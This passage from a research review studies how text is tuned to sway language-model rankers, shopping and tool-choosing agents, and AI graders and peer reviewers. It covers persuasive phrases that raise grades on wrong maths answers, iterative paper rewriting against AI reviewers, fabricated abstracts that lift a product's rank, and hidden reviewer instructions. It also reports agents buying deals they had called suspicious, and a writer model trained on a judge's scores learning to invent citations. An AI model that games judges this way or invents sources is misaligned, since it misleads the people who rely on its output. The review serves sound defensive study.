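| Zero-Shot snippet | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

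No filter eliminated the feedback search's advantage, but the combined filter cut it by at least half. The amount that remained after the judge's filtering depended heavily on which model wrote the snippets, even though the two models' gains were equal without filtering.

The judge most often flagged quotations, references and statistics, the additions that Aggarwal and colleagues recommended to honest site owners. This may be because evidence that a small model adds to a product description tends to look pasted in. But the judge is given only the text, so it can't distinguish a laboratory's figure from one generated by GPT-4o mini. The false-alarm rates were measured on unedited descriptions, so they don't show how often the judge would flag descriptions with real test results added by the seller.

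Thresholds also failed to carry over from one catalogue to another. The researchers set the judge's threshold for 5% false alarms on four datasets, then applied it to the fifth. The judge flagged 43% of the original descriptions of Kumar and Lakkaraju's invented products. The keyword list flagged 20% of the original *C-SEO Bench* texts, because ordinary news and debate articles use many of the same words. A shop that turned on either filter without testing it on its own listings could penalize many ordinary sellers.

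### The apparent conflict over references

References and an authoritative tone raise a product's rank in these results. But Wan and colleagues found that closer relevance to the question helped a passage, while references and similar signs of credibility didn't.

A difference between the tasks probably explains most of this. Wan and colleagues' passages were competing answers to a contested question, and some matched the question more closely than others. In *GEO-Bench*, a product list might contain only blenders, and the user asks only for a blender. Every item matches that request about equally well, so the ranker has to rely on other differences, which are mostly claims of quality.

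Two details in the benchmark fit this explanation. First, the cross-encoder scores only how well a text matches the query, and its results were much as Wan and colleagues would expect. References gained 0.00, quotations lost 0.10, and the summary at the top gained 0.29. Second, on the *C-SEO Bench* items, half of which are articles or web pages rather than products, references gained only 0.03 and quotations 0.04, compared with 0.17 to 0.21 on the two largest product sets. This second comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers only 60 targets and the smaller product catalogues also showed small gains.

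The age of the models may also matter. Wan and colleagues used models from 2023 and had an early Claude model make their edits. Running both tasks on the same current model would show how much of the disagreement is due to the task, but nobody has done this.

### Small rankers, short lists and newer models

All of the benchmark's language-model rankers date from 2024 or earlier, and the three open ones are small. The lists have at most ten items, some descriptions are cut to 200 characters, and everything is in English. No people took part, so the benchmark doesn't show whether shoppers would notice the edits or be persuaded by them. As in most of this literature, the target is always among the items the ranker receives.

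The shopping experiment by Bagga and colleagues is the closest match to this test on stronger models. It also edits one listing in ten and counts how many places it moves, so dividing its figures by nine converts them to NRG. Averaged over seven rewriting models given the plain one-sentence prompt, the gain was 0.07 when Llama 4 Maverick ranked the listings, 0.04 with DeepSeek V3.2, about 0.01 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and almost exactly zero with Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.

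The largest gain was 0.12, when Llama 4 Maverick ranked Claude's rewrites. This matched the best rewrite in *GEO-Bench*. When GPT-5 was the ranker, its own rewrites did best, with a gain of 0.05, and Claude's rewrites lowered the listing.

The two open-weight rankers moved more than the three closed ones, which suggests that a benchmark built on small open models overstates what a rewrite would do in a leading commercial system. The design of Bagga and colleagues' test may also have limited the gains. Their ranking prompt also asked for a list of manipulative descriptions, which may have made the rankers more resistant to rewrites. Their shoppers' requests averaged 59 words and included budgets and past disappointments, which gave the rankers far more information than a request for "a blender" would. They also found that longer descriptions were no more likely to rise, so length alone doesn't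 explain the gains that did appear.

Tests on models from 2026 each use their own protocol. *SafeGEO* (2026) applies 22 kinds of edit to sources read by Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model. It compares them with a truthful rewrite in the same format, a control that most earlier experiments lack. The edits designed to look realistic produced especially large gains over that control. In one printed example from *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), repeated revision took a business from unranked to first in an answer by Claude Sonnet 5. A writer who gets feedback can evidently still sway newer models. Neither study uses the benchmark's texts or prompt, so how far these models move on the NRG scale is unknown.

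### Comparing methods under equal permissions

*GEO-Bench* uses one prompt and one score for all methods, but the comparison is still uneven. The strings and snippets are added to the end of an otherwise unchanged description, while the rewrites replace the whole description. Wen and colleagues object to this kind of comparison. In *Humanity's Last Choice*, published in October 2026, they propose that researchers declare in advance which edits are allowed and compare only methods that follow the same rules.

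They describe an edit along three dimensions. The layer is the part of the source that changes, such as wording, factual content, document structure, or instructions addressed to the model. The action is how that part changes: insert, delete, substitute, rephrase, reorder, compress or restructure. The signal is the cue the edit is meant to strengthen, such as authority, evidence or prominence. A tuned string of gibberish has a layer and an action, but they label its signal "unspecified" because nobody can say what cue it gives.

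A method then has to solve a constrained problem:

$$r^* \in \arg\max_{r(x) \in C(x)} J_M(q, r(x))$$

Here $x$ is the original page, $r(x)$ is the edited page, $J_M$ is the page's visibility when system $M$ answers the query $q$, and $C(x)$ is the set of edited pages that the rules allow. Two optimizers have equal permissions when they have the same $C(x)$.

In Wen and colleagues' example, a method may only reorder a page's existing units. Suppose a coffee-machine page has four paragraphs, on the water tank, the warranty, an independent test, and the noise it makes. A method may move the test result to the top, but it must keep every paragraph word for word. If it also deletes the admission that the machine is loud, the edit is invalid, even if the page ranks much higher.

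Some of the benchmark's comparisons come close to meeting this standard. GPT-4o mini gained 0.042 when it could only append a snippet and 0.125 when it could rewrite the whole description to improve its content, with no feedback in either case. The greater freedom to edit probably explains most of that difference, although the instructions differed too. Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.053 with one appended snippet and 0.179 when it could revise the snippet after seeing the resulting rank. The editing permissions were nearly the same, but feedback may not explain all of the increase because the search prompt also named the competing products.

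The proposal would also require measuring whether the edited page stays within the rules and whether the system still gives the user a good answer, neither of which *GEO-Bench* measures. An edit can get the same NRG whether it lifts the best blender or the worst one to first place.

*Humanity's Last Choice* is a position paper with no experiments, so it does not test whether independent readers would classify the same edit the same way. They seem most likely to disagree about signals, since adding a citation could count as authority, evidence or both. The paper also acknowledges the objection that a fixed list of permitted edits would leave out strategies nobody has thought of yet. It proposes publishing new versions of the list and keeping the old scores attached to the old versions.

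## What listing text does to agents that buy

Language models that rank descriptions have little to compare except the sellers' claims. A shopping agent usually also sees each product's price, star rating and number of reviews, so wording might affect its choice less. But it buys only one product, so wording could still determine which one it buys when the options are otherwise close.

The most careful evidence comes from ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator), a mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built. They used it to measure how three 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, respond to everything on a results page. They then had another model rewrite product titles to measure the additional effect.

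### What moves a purchase in ACES

The shop has eight product categories: fitness watches, iPhone covers, mousepads, office lamps, staplers, toilet paper, toothpaste and washing machines. Each has eight listings copied from Amazon. The models' choices differed even when the researchers changed only the order of the listings. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of trials, while the other two models bought it in about 25%. Some stapler brands never sold.

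To find out why products sold, the researchers generated 500 random versions of the page for each category. In each version, they shuffled the products' positions and multiplied each price by a random factor, usually keeping it within about a third of the original. They also varied ratings and review counts at random, so a product rated 4.5 might show anything from 4.1 to 4.9. Between one and four listings carried a "Sponsored" tag, one of the others had an "Overall Pick" badge, and another had a warning such as "Only 3 Remaining". Since all of this was random, a product that sells better with the badge does so because of the badge and not because good products tend to earn one.

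The researchers then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices among several options. It gives product $j$ on page $i$ a score:

$$U_{ij} = \beta_{\text{pos}}^{\top} x_{ij} + \sum_{\text{tag}} \beta_{\text{tag}} \mathbf{1}\{\text{tag}_{ij}\} + \beta_{\text{price}} \ln(\text{price}_{ij}) + \beta_{\text{rating}}\, \text{rating}_{ij} + \beta_{\text{rev}} \ln(\text{reviews}_{ij}) + \theta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

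The first term adds points for the product's row and column, and the second adds or subtracts points for each tag it carries. The next three cover price, rating and number of reviews. Price and reviews enter as logarithms, so a 10% discount counts the same on a stapler as on a washing machine. The constant $\theta_j$ stands for everything else about the product, including its brand, picture and title, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random variation. If $V_{ij}$ is the score without the random part, the chance of a purchase is:

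$$\Pr(j \text{ chosen on page } i) = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{V_{ik}}}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge has a coefficient of 1.06. Suppose a lamp sells 10% of the time without the badge. The badge multiplies its term in the formula by $e^{1.06}$, or about 2.9, and leaves the other seven products' 90% alone:

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{1.06}}{0.9 + 0.1\,e^{1.06}} = 24.3\%$$

The same calculation puts every cue on one scale. This table shows the new chance of purchase for a product that starts at 10%, with the other products' scores unchanged:

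| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 star | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price cut by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| "Only X Remaining" tag | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

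With all three models, an extra tenth of a star increases a product's sales more than a 10% discount does, and the platform controls the two strongest cues. The researchers also calculate how much a seller could raise the price in exchange for each cue without losing sales. With Claude Sonnet 4, a move to the top row is worth a price increase of 113%, so a $30 lamp could cost about $64 there and sell as well as it did in a lower row. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move is worth an increase of only 17%, but the badge is worth 138%.

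The two tags at the bottom of the table are common nudges, cues meant to steer a choice without changing what is on offer. Scarcity warnings had no clear effect on two of the models and made Gemini less likely to buy. The "Sponsored" tag lowered sales with all three, but advertising can still be worthwhile because the advertiser also pays for a better position. The gain from the top row far outweighs the loss from the tag with Claude and GPT-4.1, while the two nearly cancel out with Gemini.

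Agents also sometimes passed over plainly better products. In a separate test, all eight products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one of the others 29% of the time and the older GPT-4o 72% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Some explanations were odd, such as preferring the "standard" price after noticing a cheaper item, or attributing the discount to a display error.

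The user's instructions can change these weights a great deal. Under the default prompt, a 10% discount raised the odds of a purchase by about 20%. When the researchers told the agents to ignore position and prioritize price, the same discount raised the odds by 81% for Claude, 101% for Gemini and 165% for GPT-4.1, and the "Overall Pick" badge lost most of its effect.

### Rewriting one title

The logit model can't isolate the effect of wording, because the title is part of the constant $\theta_j$. Allouah and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment. They recorded 200 purchases in each category, changing only the order of the products, and then picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. They gave GPT-4.1, acting for the seller, a screenshot of the shop, the product's real features and every competitor's market share, and asked it to suggest a better title without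 making up features or adding irrelevant keywords. They then put the new title in the shop and repeated the 200 trials with the same product orders.

The new titles raised market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In three-quarters of the 24 combinations of category and model, though, there was no statistically significant change. Nearly all the benefit came from a few products:

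| Product with the new title | Buying model | Gain in market share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone cover | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6 |
| Mousepad | GPT-4.1 | 21.8 |
| Office lamp | GPT-4.1 | 16.3 |
| Toilet paper | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4 |
| iPhone cover | Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.0 |
| Toothpaste | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0 |

These six gains account for roughly 90% of the total across all 24 combinations. The other 18 average about half a point each.

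Almost no seller would therefore see the average change. A seller with a single product will most likely see no change, but might see its sales double. A company with thousands of listings could expect something closer to the average, and would do better if it tested each title and kept only the ones that worked. Testing takes many trials, because for a product with a fifth of the market, a change of less than about eight percentage points is hard to tell from chance with 200 purchases with each title. Some of the 18 may therefore have had modest gains or losses that went undetected. At the usual threshold for significance, about one of the 24 would also look like a success by chance, though chance is unlikely to explain a gain of more than 20 points.

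The seller would also need to know which model its customers' agents run on. The mousepad's new title gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, which had written it, but only 5.3 with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini.

That title shows how mild a successful edit can be. The product was a leather-look desk pad from Aothia, and its old title already said that it was non-slip and waterproof. The new one moved those words forward, dropped some repetition and added the word "Large". Amazon Basics, MROCO and SteelSeries all lost sales to the pad, although no product, price or rating had changed. This is better evidence for honest rewriting than most of the visibility experiments, because the seller's model worked from a list of real features. It also shows how arbitrary the reward can be, since the reordering gave buyers nothing new.

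### A new model can change the bestseller

During the study, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, and the researchers repeated the test in the same shop. The most popular office lamp changed from a TORCHSTAR to a SUNMORY, and the most popular toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. A Fitbit Versa watch lost 25.1 percentage points of market share, and a Kenmore washing machine lost 25.6. The preview version was slightly more likely to pick products from the bottom row of the page, while the official release was more likely to pick from the top.

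An update that sellers could not predict therefore affected some products more than the best title edit did. It could also erase the benefit of a title tuned to the old version. Models that kept the same name changed less. The researchers repeated their main experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 after about seven weeks and found no significant changes, though Gemini's preference for the top row had grown.

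Models released in 2026 still choose different products from the same search results. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* describes an informal test in October 2026 on real listings from Shopify, a company that runs online shops for other businesses. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 each received the same 20 search results and chose one product, 50 times per search. The three models did not all agree in any of the six searches. For "coffee beans", Haiku and Sonnet most often chose the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus chose a medium roast 48 times out of 50 because it seemed the safest choice for someone with no stated preference. A dark roast seller could lose the sale when Opus is the buyer, however well it wrote the listing.

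### Praise in software listings

Agents also choose software. An agent that has to send an email or look up a forecast may find several tools for the job in a registry, a public directory where each provider describes its own tool. The listings often have no price, rating or reviews, so the agent has much less information besides the wording to base its choice on.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested how much plain sales talk affects which tool a model chooses. Each trial gave a model one request and two tool listings, and the model had to call one of the tools. Both listings described the same function at about the same length, but one also had at least a sentence of praise that made no checkable claim. Wang ran every pair in both orders, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The models were GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, two small OpenAI models.

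The four kinds of praise correspond to familiar advertising techniques that play on people's biases. The figures are percentage points added to the praised tool's share of choices:

| Praise | Example | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | 31 | 39 |
| Social proof | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | 18 | 16 |
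| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | 7 | 24 |
| Promised outcome | "Leave your users delighted" | 6 | 4 |
| All four together | – | 44 | 43 |

If two equivalent tools each start with about half the choices, 44 points is close to the largest gain possible. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a forecast grid, helped a tool about as much as one superlative did. Wang kept three further types of task aside for a final check. The four kinds of praise together still had an effect in those tasks, but no single kind had a significant effect after a correction for multiple tests. The results are also provisional because independent raters have not yet confirmed that each phrase expresses the kind of praise it is meant to.

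Praise is more worrying when it leads a model to pick a tool that can't do the task. Wang tested this by giving the praised tool a limit that ruled it out. When the limit was a region or language, neither model picked the wrong tool. When the limit was a number too small for the task, praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. The worst case was a request to handle a 300 MB file, with one tool limited to 5 MB and the other to 2 GB. Nano picked the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. Wang split the results this way only after seeing the data, and only a few tasks had numeric limits, so the pattern needs another test.

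Order had an even larger effect than praise when the two listings were identical. In both models, the first listing's share was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's. In an earlier exploratory study by Wang, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second listing instead. Of the five models in that study, it was also the least affected by sales text, but it still chose a listing full of sales text over a neutral one 68% of the time.

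These effects are far larger than the average gain from a new title in ACES, and differences in study design explain much of the gap. Wang's agents chose between two nearly identical tools on wording alone, while the ACES agents chose among eight different products with prices, ratings and pictures. Wording seems to matter most when the agent has little else to compare. In Wang's exploratory study, a star rating lowered the promoted tool's share by 13 to 42 points, depending on the model.

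Praise also had less effect when the listing gave better information. When the registry put each tool's limits in labelled fields and removed the sales text, nano picked the capable tool 88% of the time on tasks with numeric limits, up from 49% with praise and ordinary prose. A "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models, a much larger effect than in ACES, but it barely affected DeepSeek-V3.

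Sellers can also have agents write their listings. *Toolflation* (2026) creates markets in which ten seller agents run on the same model and a coding agent is the buyer. The buyer is one of two current products, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 or Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the markets, the sellers use models from five companies. Two model judges count the unsupported claims in each description at the start and end. The paper concludes that seller agents distort these markets by spontaneously optimizing their descriptions. Because all ten sellers can revise their listings, the experiment is about effects on a whole market. A gain for one seller doesn't show that descriptions became more useful.

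### Buyers that stop looking early

An agent can only respond to text it reads. ACES puts everything on one screen, but real shopping often means opening pages and asking for details. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* reports a test of this kind of shopping from a non-peer-reviewed working paper by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. Eight models chose between coffee products and had to request each detail, such as price or package weight, separately.

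When the goal was vaguely worded and information was free, the agents chose the lowest price per unit of weight in 89% of sessions. This fell to 29% when each request for information carried a simulated charge of $10, because the agents often didn't request the weight. When clearly told to find the lowest price per unit of weight, they did so in 83% of sessions despite the charge. The charge is artificial, but the result suggests that a fact on a second page may not help a seller if the agent decides before reaching it.

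In 2025, Microsoft and Arizona State University saw similar behaviour in Magentic Marketplace, a larger simulation in which 100 buyer agents spent fake money at 300 businesses run by seller agents. According to Sumsub (2025), an identity-verification company, buyers with many search results consistently took the first offer that was good enough instead of comparing the rest. ArnoldIT's *Smart Shopping* (2025), a blog post that draws on press coverage, adds that leading models performed poorly when given 100 results at once. If buyers stop at the first acceptable offer, a seller gains more by answering quickly than by writing the best description.

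Sumsub reports that malicious sellers in that market also duped the buyers easily. Unlike ACES, the simulation let sellers and buyers deal with each other, which makes it closer to a market in which agents negotiate. But it mixes the effect of a seller's words with the effect of arriving first, so it can't show how much changing the text alone would achieve.

A claim's effect can also depend on what the agent finds elsewhere. Portfolio's *Az óvatos AI is manipulálható* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, describes an experiment by Tim Davidson, Marija Šakota, Robert West and Joshua Joseph. Eight commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked seven offers for beauty products, food supplements, jobs or places to stay. One offer was described as free of something the researchers had invented, such as an ingredient or a contract clause.

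The sentence alone hardly changed the offer's rank and sometimes lowered it. When the models could also read machine-written abstracts of research papers that described the invented thing as harmful, the offer rose from lower down into the top two. The models ranked the offers and did not buy them, but the experiment shows that testing the listing alone can miss what a seller could do with a few fabricated pages.

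### The fake-deal test

In November 2026, Slobodan Manic, who writes about websites and AI agents, tested whether newer models would buy an offer that was too good to be true. *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine models completed 6,156 Christmas shopping runs and that only Claude Opus never bought the fake. A Russian account of the test, *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), explains that only 3,240 runs included a fake deal and that the models bought it in 1,202 of them, or 37%.

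The fake listings had a perfect 5.0 rating and tens of thousands of reviews, and sold for a quarter or a fifth of the normal price. One was a $6 candle with 39,000 reviews among similar candles at $24 to $40. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the fakes in all 360 runs. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 bought them in 60% of runs, and Gemini 4 Argon in 16%.

The user's request made a large difference. With no stated preference, the models bought the fake 19% of the time. A request for the best product raised that to 40%, and a request for the best value raised it to 53%. In ACES, telling an agent to prioritize price made it a more careful shopper, but here a similar instruction made it more likely to buy the fake. The models also bought the fake more often when it came first (65% of runs) than when it came anywhere else (34%).

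In 315 runs, the models described the offer as suspicious, but they still bought it in 137 of those runs. Only ten runs included a question to the user, and none of the questions was about the price.

The test has several weaknesses as evidence about real purchases. The shops and products were invented, and no money changed hands. Manic ran the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many companies' models, rather than through the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps, which may have extra checks. The fakes also combined a low price, a perfect rating and a huge number of reviews, so the headline result can't show which of these attracted the models. And because the fakes used numbers to attract the models, the test provides little evidence about persuasive wording.

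Even so, 37% is lower than the ACES results would suggest. With Claude Sonnet 4's coefficients, a fivefold price cut and a rating 0.3 stars above the competition would raise a product's share of purchases from 10% to about 87%, before counting the extra reviews. This calculation applies the formula far beyond the prices that Allouah and colleagues tested, and the models are different. But the gap suggests that at least some newer models do more than add up attractive numbers.

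Numbers in a real shopping catalogue can also mislead an agent. In a test on Shopify's catalogue, reported in Search Engine Journal's *Shopify Now Lets Stores Pay The Company Behind Your AI Shopping Agent*, two Claude models picked the same water bottle 84 times out of 100. The catalogue listed 447,221 reviews for the bottle, but the store's own page showed 6,537. Since late October 2026, Shopify's documentation has described a preview programme in which some search results for agents carry a commission for the company that built the agent. The commission appears beside the price, rating and review count, where the model can read it. Search Engine Journal hasn't tested whether a higher commission changes what an agent buys.

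## Writing aimed at models that grade and review

Teachers, conference organizers, employers and search companies also use language models to judge text. A writer can tailor a text to get a higher score from these models, much as a seller tailors a listing to get a sale from a shopping agent. In 2026, AAAI, a large AI conference, supplied model-written reviews alongside human ones. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection software labelled 21% of 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as fully AI-generated.

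A model acting as a judge scores only the text it receives, and normally can't check the work behind it by rerunning an experiment or calling a former employer. In the texts that models learn from, good work tends to be longer, more confident, better referenced and more neatly laid out than bad work. A judge that has learned these correlations can give a higher score to text with these features even when the work is no better. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) points out that a model that reads only a research paper's abstract can detect a claim of originality but can't verify it.

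Some edits deserve a better score because they improve clarity, which reviewers assess, while others make the writing more persuasive without adding merit. These effects are hard to separate in a research paper but easier in mathematics, where better presentation can't make a wrong answer correct. Authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, as *Nature* reported in July 2025. Most conferences reject such papers outright.

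### Persuasive phrases on wrong answers

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took up to 100 questions from each of six sets of maths problems, from elementary arithmetic to college level. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation, and people checked them. Fourteen model judges then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive phrase. The phrases used seven techniques.

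This table averages the published score changes over all six problem sets for three of the judges:

| Added phrase | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the judge has approved such reasoning before | +4.9% | +4.0% | +1.7% |
| Request that the score reflect the writer's effort | +2.6% | +2.6% | +1.6% |
| Appeal to the judge's role as a logical model | +4.6% | +1.1% | 0.0% |
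| Claim that an expert checked the answer | +4.6% | +0.9% | −1.0% |
| Praise for the judge's expertise | +0.5% | +0.9% | −1.1% |
| Claim that most people agree | +0.6% | −0.4% | −4.5% |
| Plea about difficult circumstances | −1.2% | −1.7% | −1.8% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but their averages include only cases where the score rose. With GPT-4o, the score fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of phrase and problem set. A student who told GPT-4o that 93% of people agreed with the answer would probably have lost marks. Pleas about hardship lowered scores with all three judges, so extra length alone doesn't explain the gains.

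The effects are also small compared with the judges' other errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the wrong solutions an average of about 4.1 out of 5 without any added phrase, and the most effective phrase added only 0.2. Some of that score may be fair credit for partly correct work, but missing the mistakes is a bigger problem than responding to flattery.

Small effects can still decide a close comparison. When Qwen2.5-14B compared pairs of solutions, one side won 36% of the time. Adding the claim about past approval raised that to 42%, while the other side's wins barely changed, so the claim mostly turned ties into wins. Combining two techniques raised this judge's scores by up to 10.6% on one problem set. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion weakened some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because the persuasive phrases appeared in its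 reasoning.

The same test doesn't quite work for essays, because an essay has no single right answer and a confident argument supported by authorities may deserve some of the credit it receives.

### Irrelevant text that still counts as relevant

Search companies and researchers use model judges to rate how well a passage answers a query. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested whether such judges notice text that doesn't belong. They took passages that a search system had ranked as the best match for a query and put a random, unrelated sentence at the start. GPT-4o still gave 53% of these passages the top score of 3, and 98% a score of at least 2. Adding a second unrelated sentence didn't change GPT-4o's scores. Llama-3.1-8B gave the top score less often, to 23% of passages with one added sentence and 13% with two.

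These scores are partly defensible, since a passage that answers the question still answers it after someone adds an irrelevant sentence. But they are also risky, because someone can attach an advertisement or abuse to a good answer. Tamber and Lin found that models generally failed to penalize even potentially hateful additions.

The judges were much better at rejecting query repetition, an old SEO trick. When a random passage began with the query repeated three times, GPT-4o never scored it as relevant. MonoT5-base, a conventional reranker, ranked such passages first 29% of the time, and BGE-base, an embedding model, did so 18% of the time. A system that combines these models could have both weaknesses, at different stages. Trained classifiers and a more carefully prompted GPT-4o often missed the inserted text, especially in unfamiliar kinds of writing. The product-text filters in *GEO-Bench*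 (2026) had similar trouble when moved between catalogues.

### Rewriting a paper for its reviewer

Three projects in 2026 tested how far an author can raise a research paper's score without doing more research. They differ in how much of the paper the writer may change and how often the writer gets feedback.

Baumann and colleagues used the simplest method, which they call paper laundering. They gave a model a paper's source file and one AI review, and asked for a single rewrite. They tried this on 60 ICLR 2026 papers with four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale, and each rewrite cost about $0.25. Most changes were stylistic, but some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

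In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstract, which is about 3.5% of a conference paper. In each of five rounds, a model wrote four versions of the abstract, and the version with the highest average score from six AI reviews became the starting point for the next round. The main test used 80 rejected conference papers, half of them written by AI. A new abstract counted as a success if it raised the average score from eight reviews by a statistically significant amount.

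About 38% of papers passed with the best of three rewriting strategies. An edit with no effect would pass about one time in 20, and three such edits would give at least one pass for at most about one paper in seven, so chance can't explain most of the result. Successful rewrites gained an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. These averages leave out the papers that failed, so they overstate what a typical author would gain. The method was weaker on 20 papers published in *Nature Communications*, succeeding on four with Gemini and one with GPT.

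*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. The researchers gave the writer both the whole paper and repeated feedback, and divided each paper into three zones. The writer could freely rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. It could rephrase the methods and analysis without changing their facts, and it couldn't change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs at all.

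Each paper then went through up to eight rounds:

1. Three AI reviews list the paper's strengths and weaknesses.
2. The writing model matches the complaints to a list of more than 20 tactics, such as comparing the paper more favourably with earlier work or presenting a gap as a deliberate choice.
3. It edits the paper, and the reviewer writes three new reviews.
4. A separate model compares the old and new reviews. The program keeps the edit only if the praise has grown, the criticism is not much harsher, and a combined score has improved.

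Yang and colleagues ran this on more than 500 unpublished papers, using the full ICLR reviewer guidelines:

| Reviewing model | Original score | After rewriting | Papers that gained at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58% |

Repeated reviews of an unchanged paper typically differed by 0.1 to 0.3 points, far less than these gains. The researchers also tested simpler methods on a subset of papers with Claude Sonnet 4. A single rewrite raised scores by 0.33 points, repeated changes to the abstract by 0.46, and repeated whole-paper edits from a fixed list of tactics by 0.90. The full system raised them by 1.53, so feedback matters here, as it does in product ranking.

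An author usually doesn't know which model will review a paper. The average gain fell from 1.42 to 0.88 when the reviewing model was different from the one used for tuning. Papers tuned on GPT-5-mini gained only 0.13 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed them. Scores also levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5 for papers with concrete experimental gaps, such as using a single dataset.

### Did the papers become better?

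Yang and colleagues use one paper to counter the argument that rewritten versions earned their higher scores by being clearer. The paper's score rose from 3 to 6 out of 10. The first review criticized it for using only two datasets. The rewrite called them "complementary data regimes", and the next review repeated the phrase as praise, although a milder version of the criticism remained. The most effective tactics changed how a paper presented its place in the field. Edits that included repositioning the related work survived 49% of the time, compared with 28% for edits that included local polishing.

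Li and colleagues also report that scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, and that the rewritten abstracts were no more fluent than the originals by a standard measure. If clarity were the main cause, presentation scores should have risen the most and fluency should have improved.

The science changed more than Yang and colleagues claim. They had three people compare 30 pairs of papers without knowing which version was original, and only 20 pairs met the researchers' own threshold for preserving the content. Experimental set-up scored 1.93 out of 2 for preservation, while the main claims scored 0.97. The list of tactics also includes removing direct admissions that the experiments are insufficient. Some papers therefore gained by claiming more or admitting less, which a careful reviewer should penalize.

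The comparison would be more convincing if human experts had scored both versions without knowing which was which. Yang and colleagues asked people whether the content matched, but didn't ask which paper deserved a better score. Li and colleagues assume that changing only the abstract doesn't affect a paper's merit, though one of their three strategies deliberately exaggerates the paper's contribution.

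Researchers who study hiring use a similar control. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) has a model reword a résumé while keeping the qualifications equivalent and the length within 10%. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) has a model polish only the summary, leaving every job title, date and number unchanged. If a screening model then ranks the candidate differently, the wording is the likely reason. A screening model may also favour text because a model wrote it, which is a separate effect from persuasion.

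### Training a writer on a judge's scores

All these writers searched for a better version of one text. A developer can instead train the writing model on a judge's scores through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. AutoGEO's small rewriter also used reinforcement learning in its second stage of training. The danger is that the model learns to write whatever the judge scores highly, including text the judge overrates.

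Suppose a judge adds two points to any answer with a citation and never checks the source. The writing model has no sources, so any citation it adds is invented and lowers the answer's true quality by one point. A plain answer with a true quality of 6 scores 6, but adding an invented citation lowers its true quality to 5 and raises its score to 7.

A simple form of training multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by the exponential of its score $s(y)$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

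$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_t(y')\,e^{s(y')}}$$

Here $\pi_t(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ after $t$ rounds. If the model starts by inventing a citation in one answer out of ten, each round multiplies the odds of an invented citation by $e$, about 2.7:

| Rounds of training | Answers with an invented citation | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
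| 0 | 10% | 6.10 | 5.90 |
| 1 | 23% | 6.23 | 5.77 |
| 3 | 69% | 6.69 | 5.31 |
| 5 | 94% | 6.94 | 5.06 |

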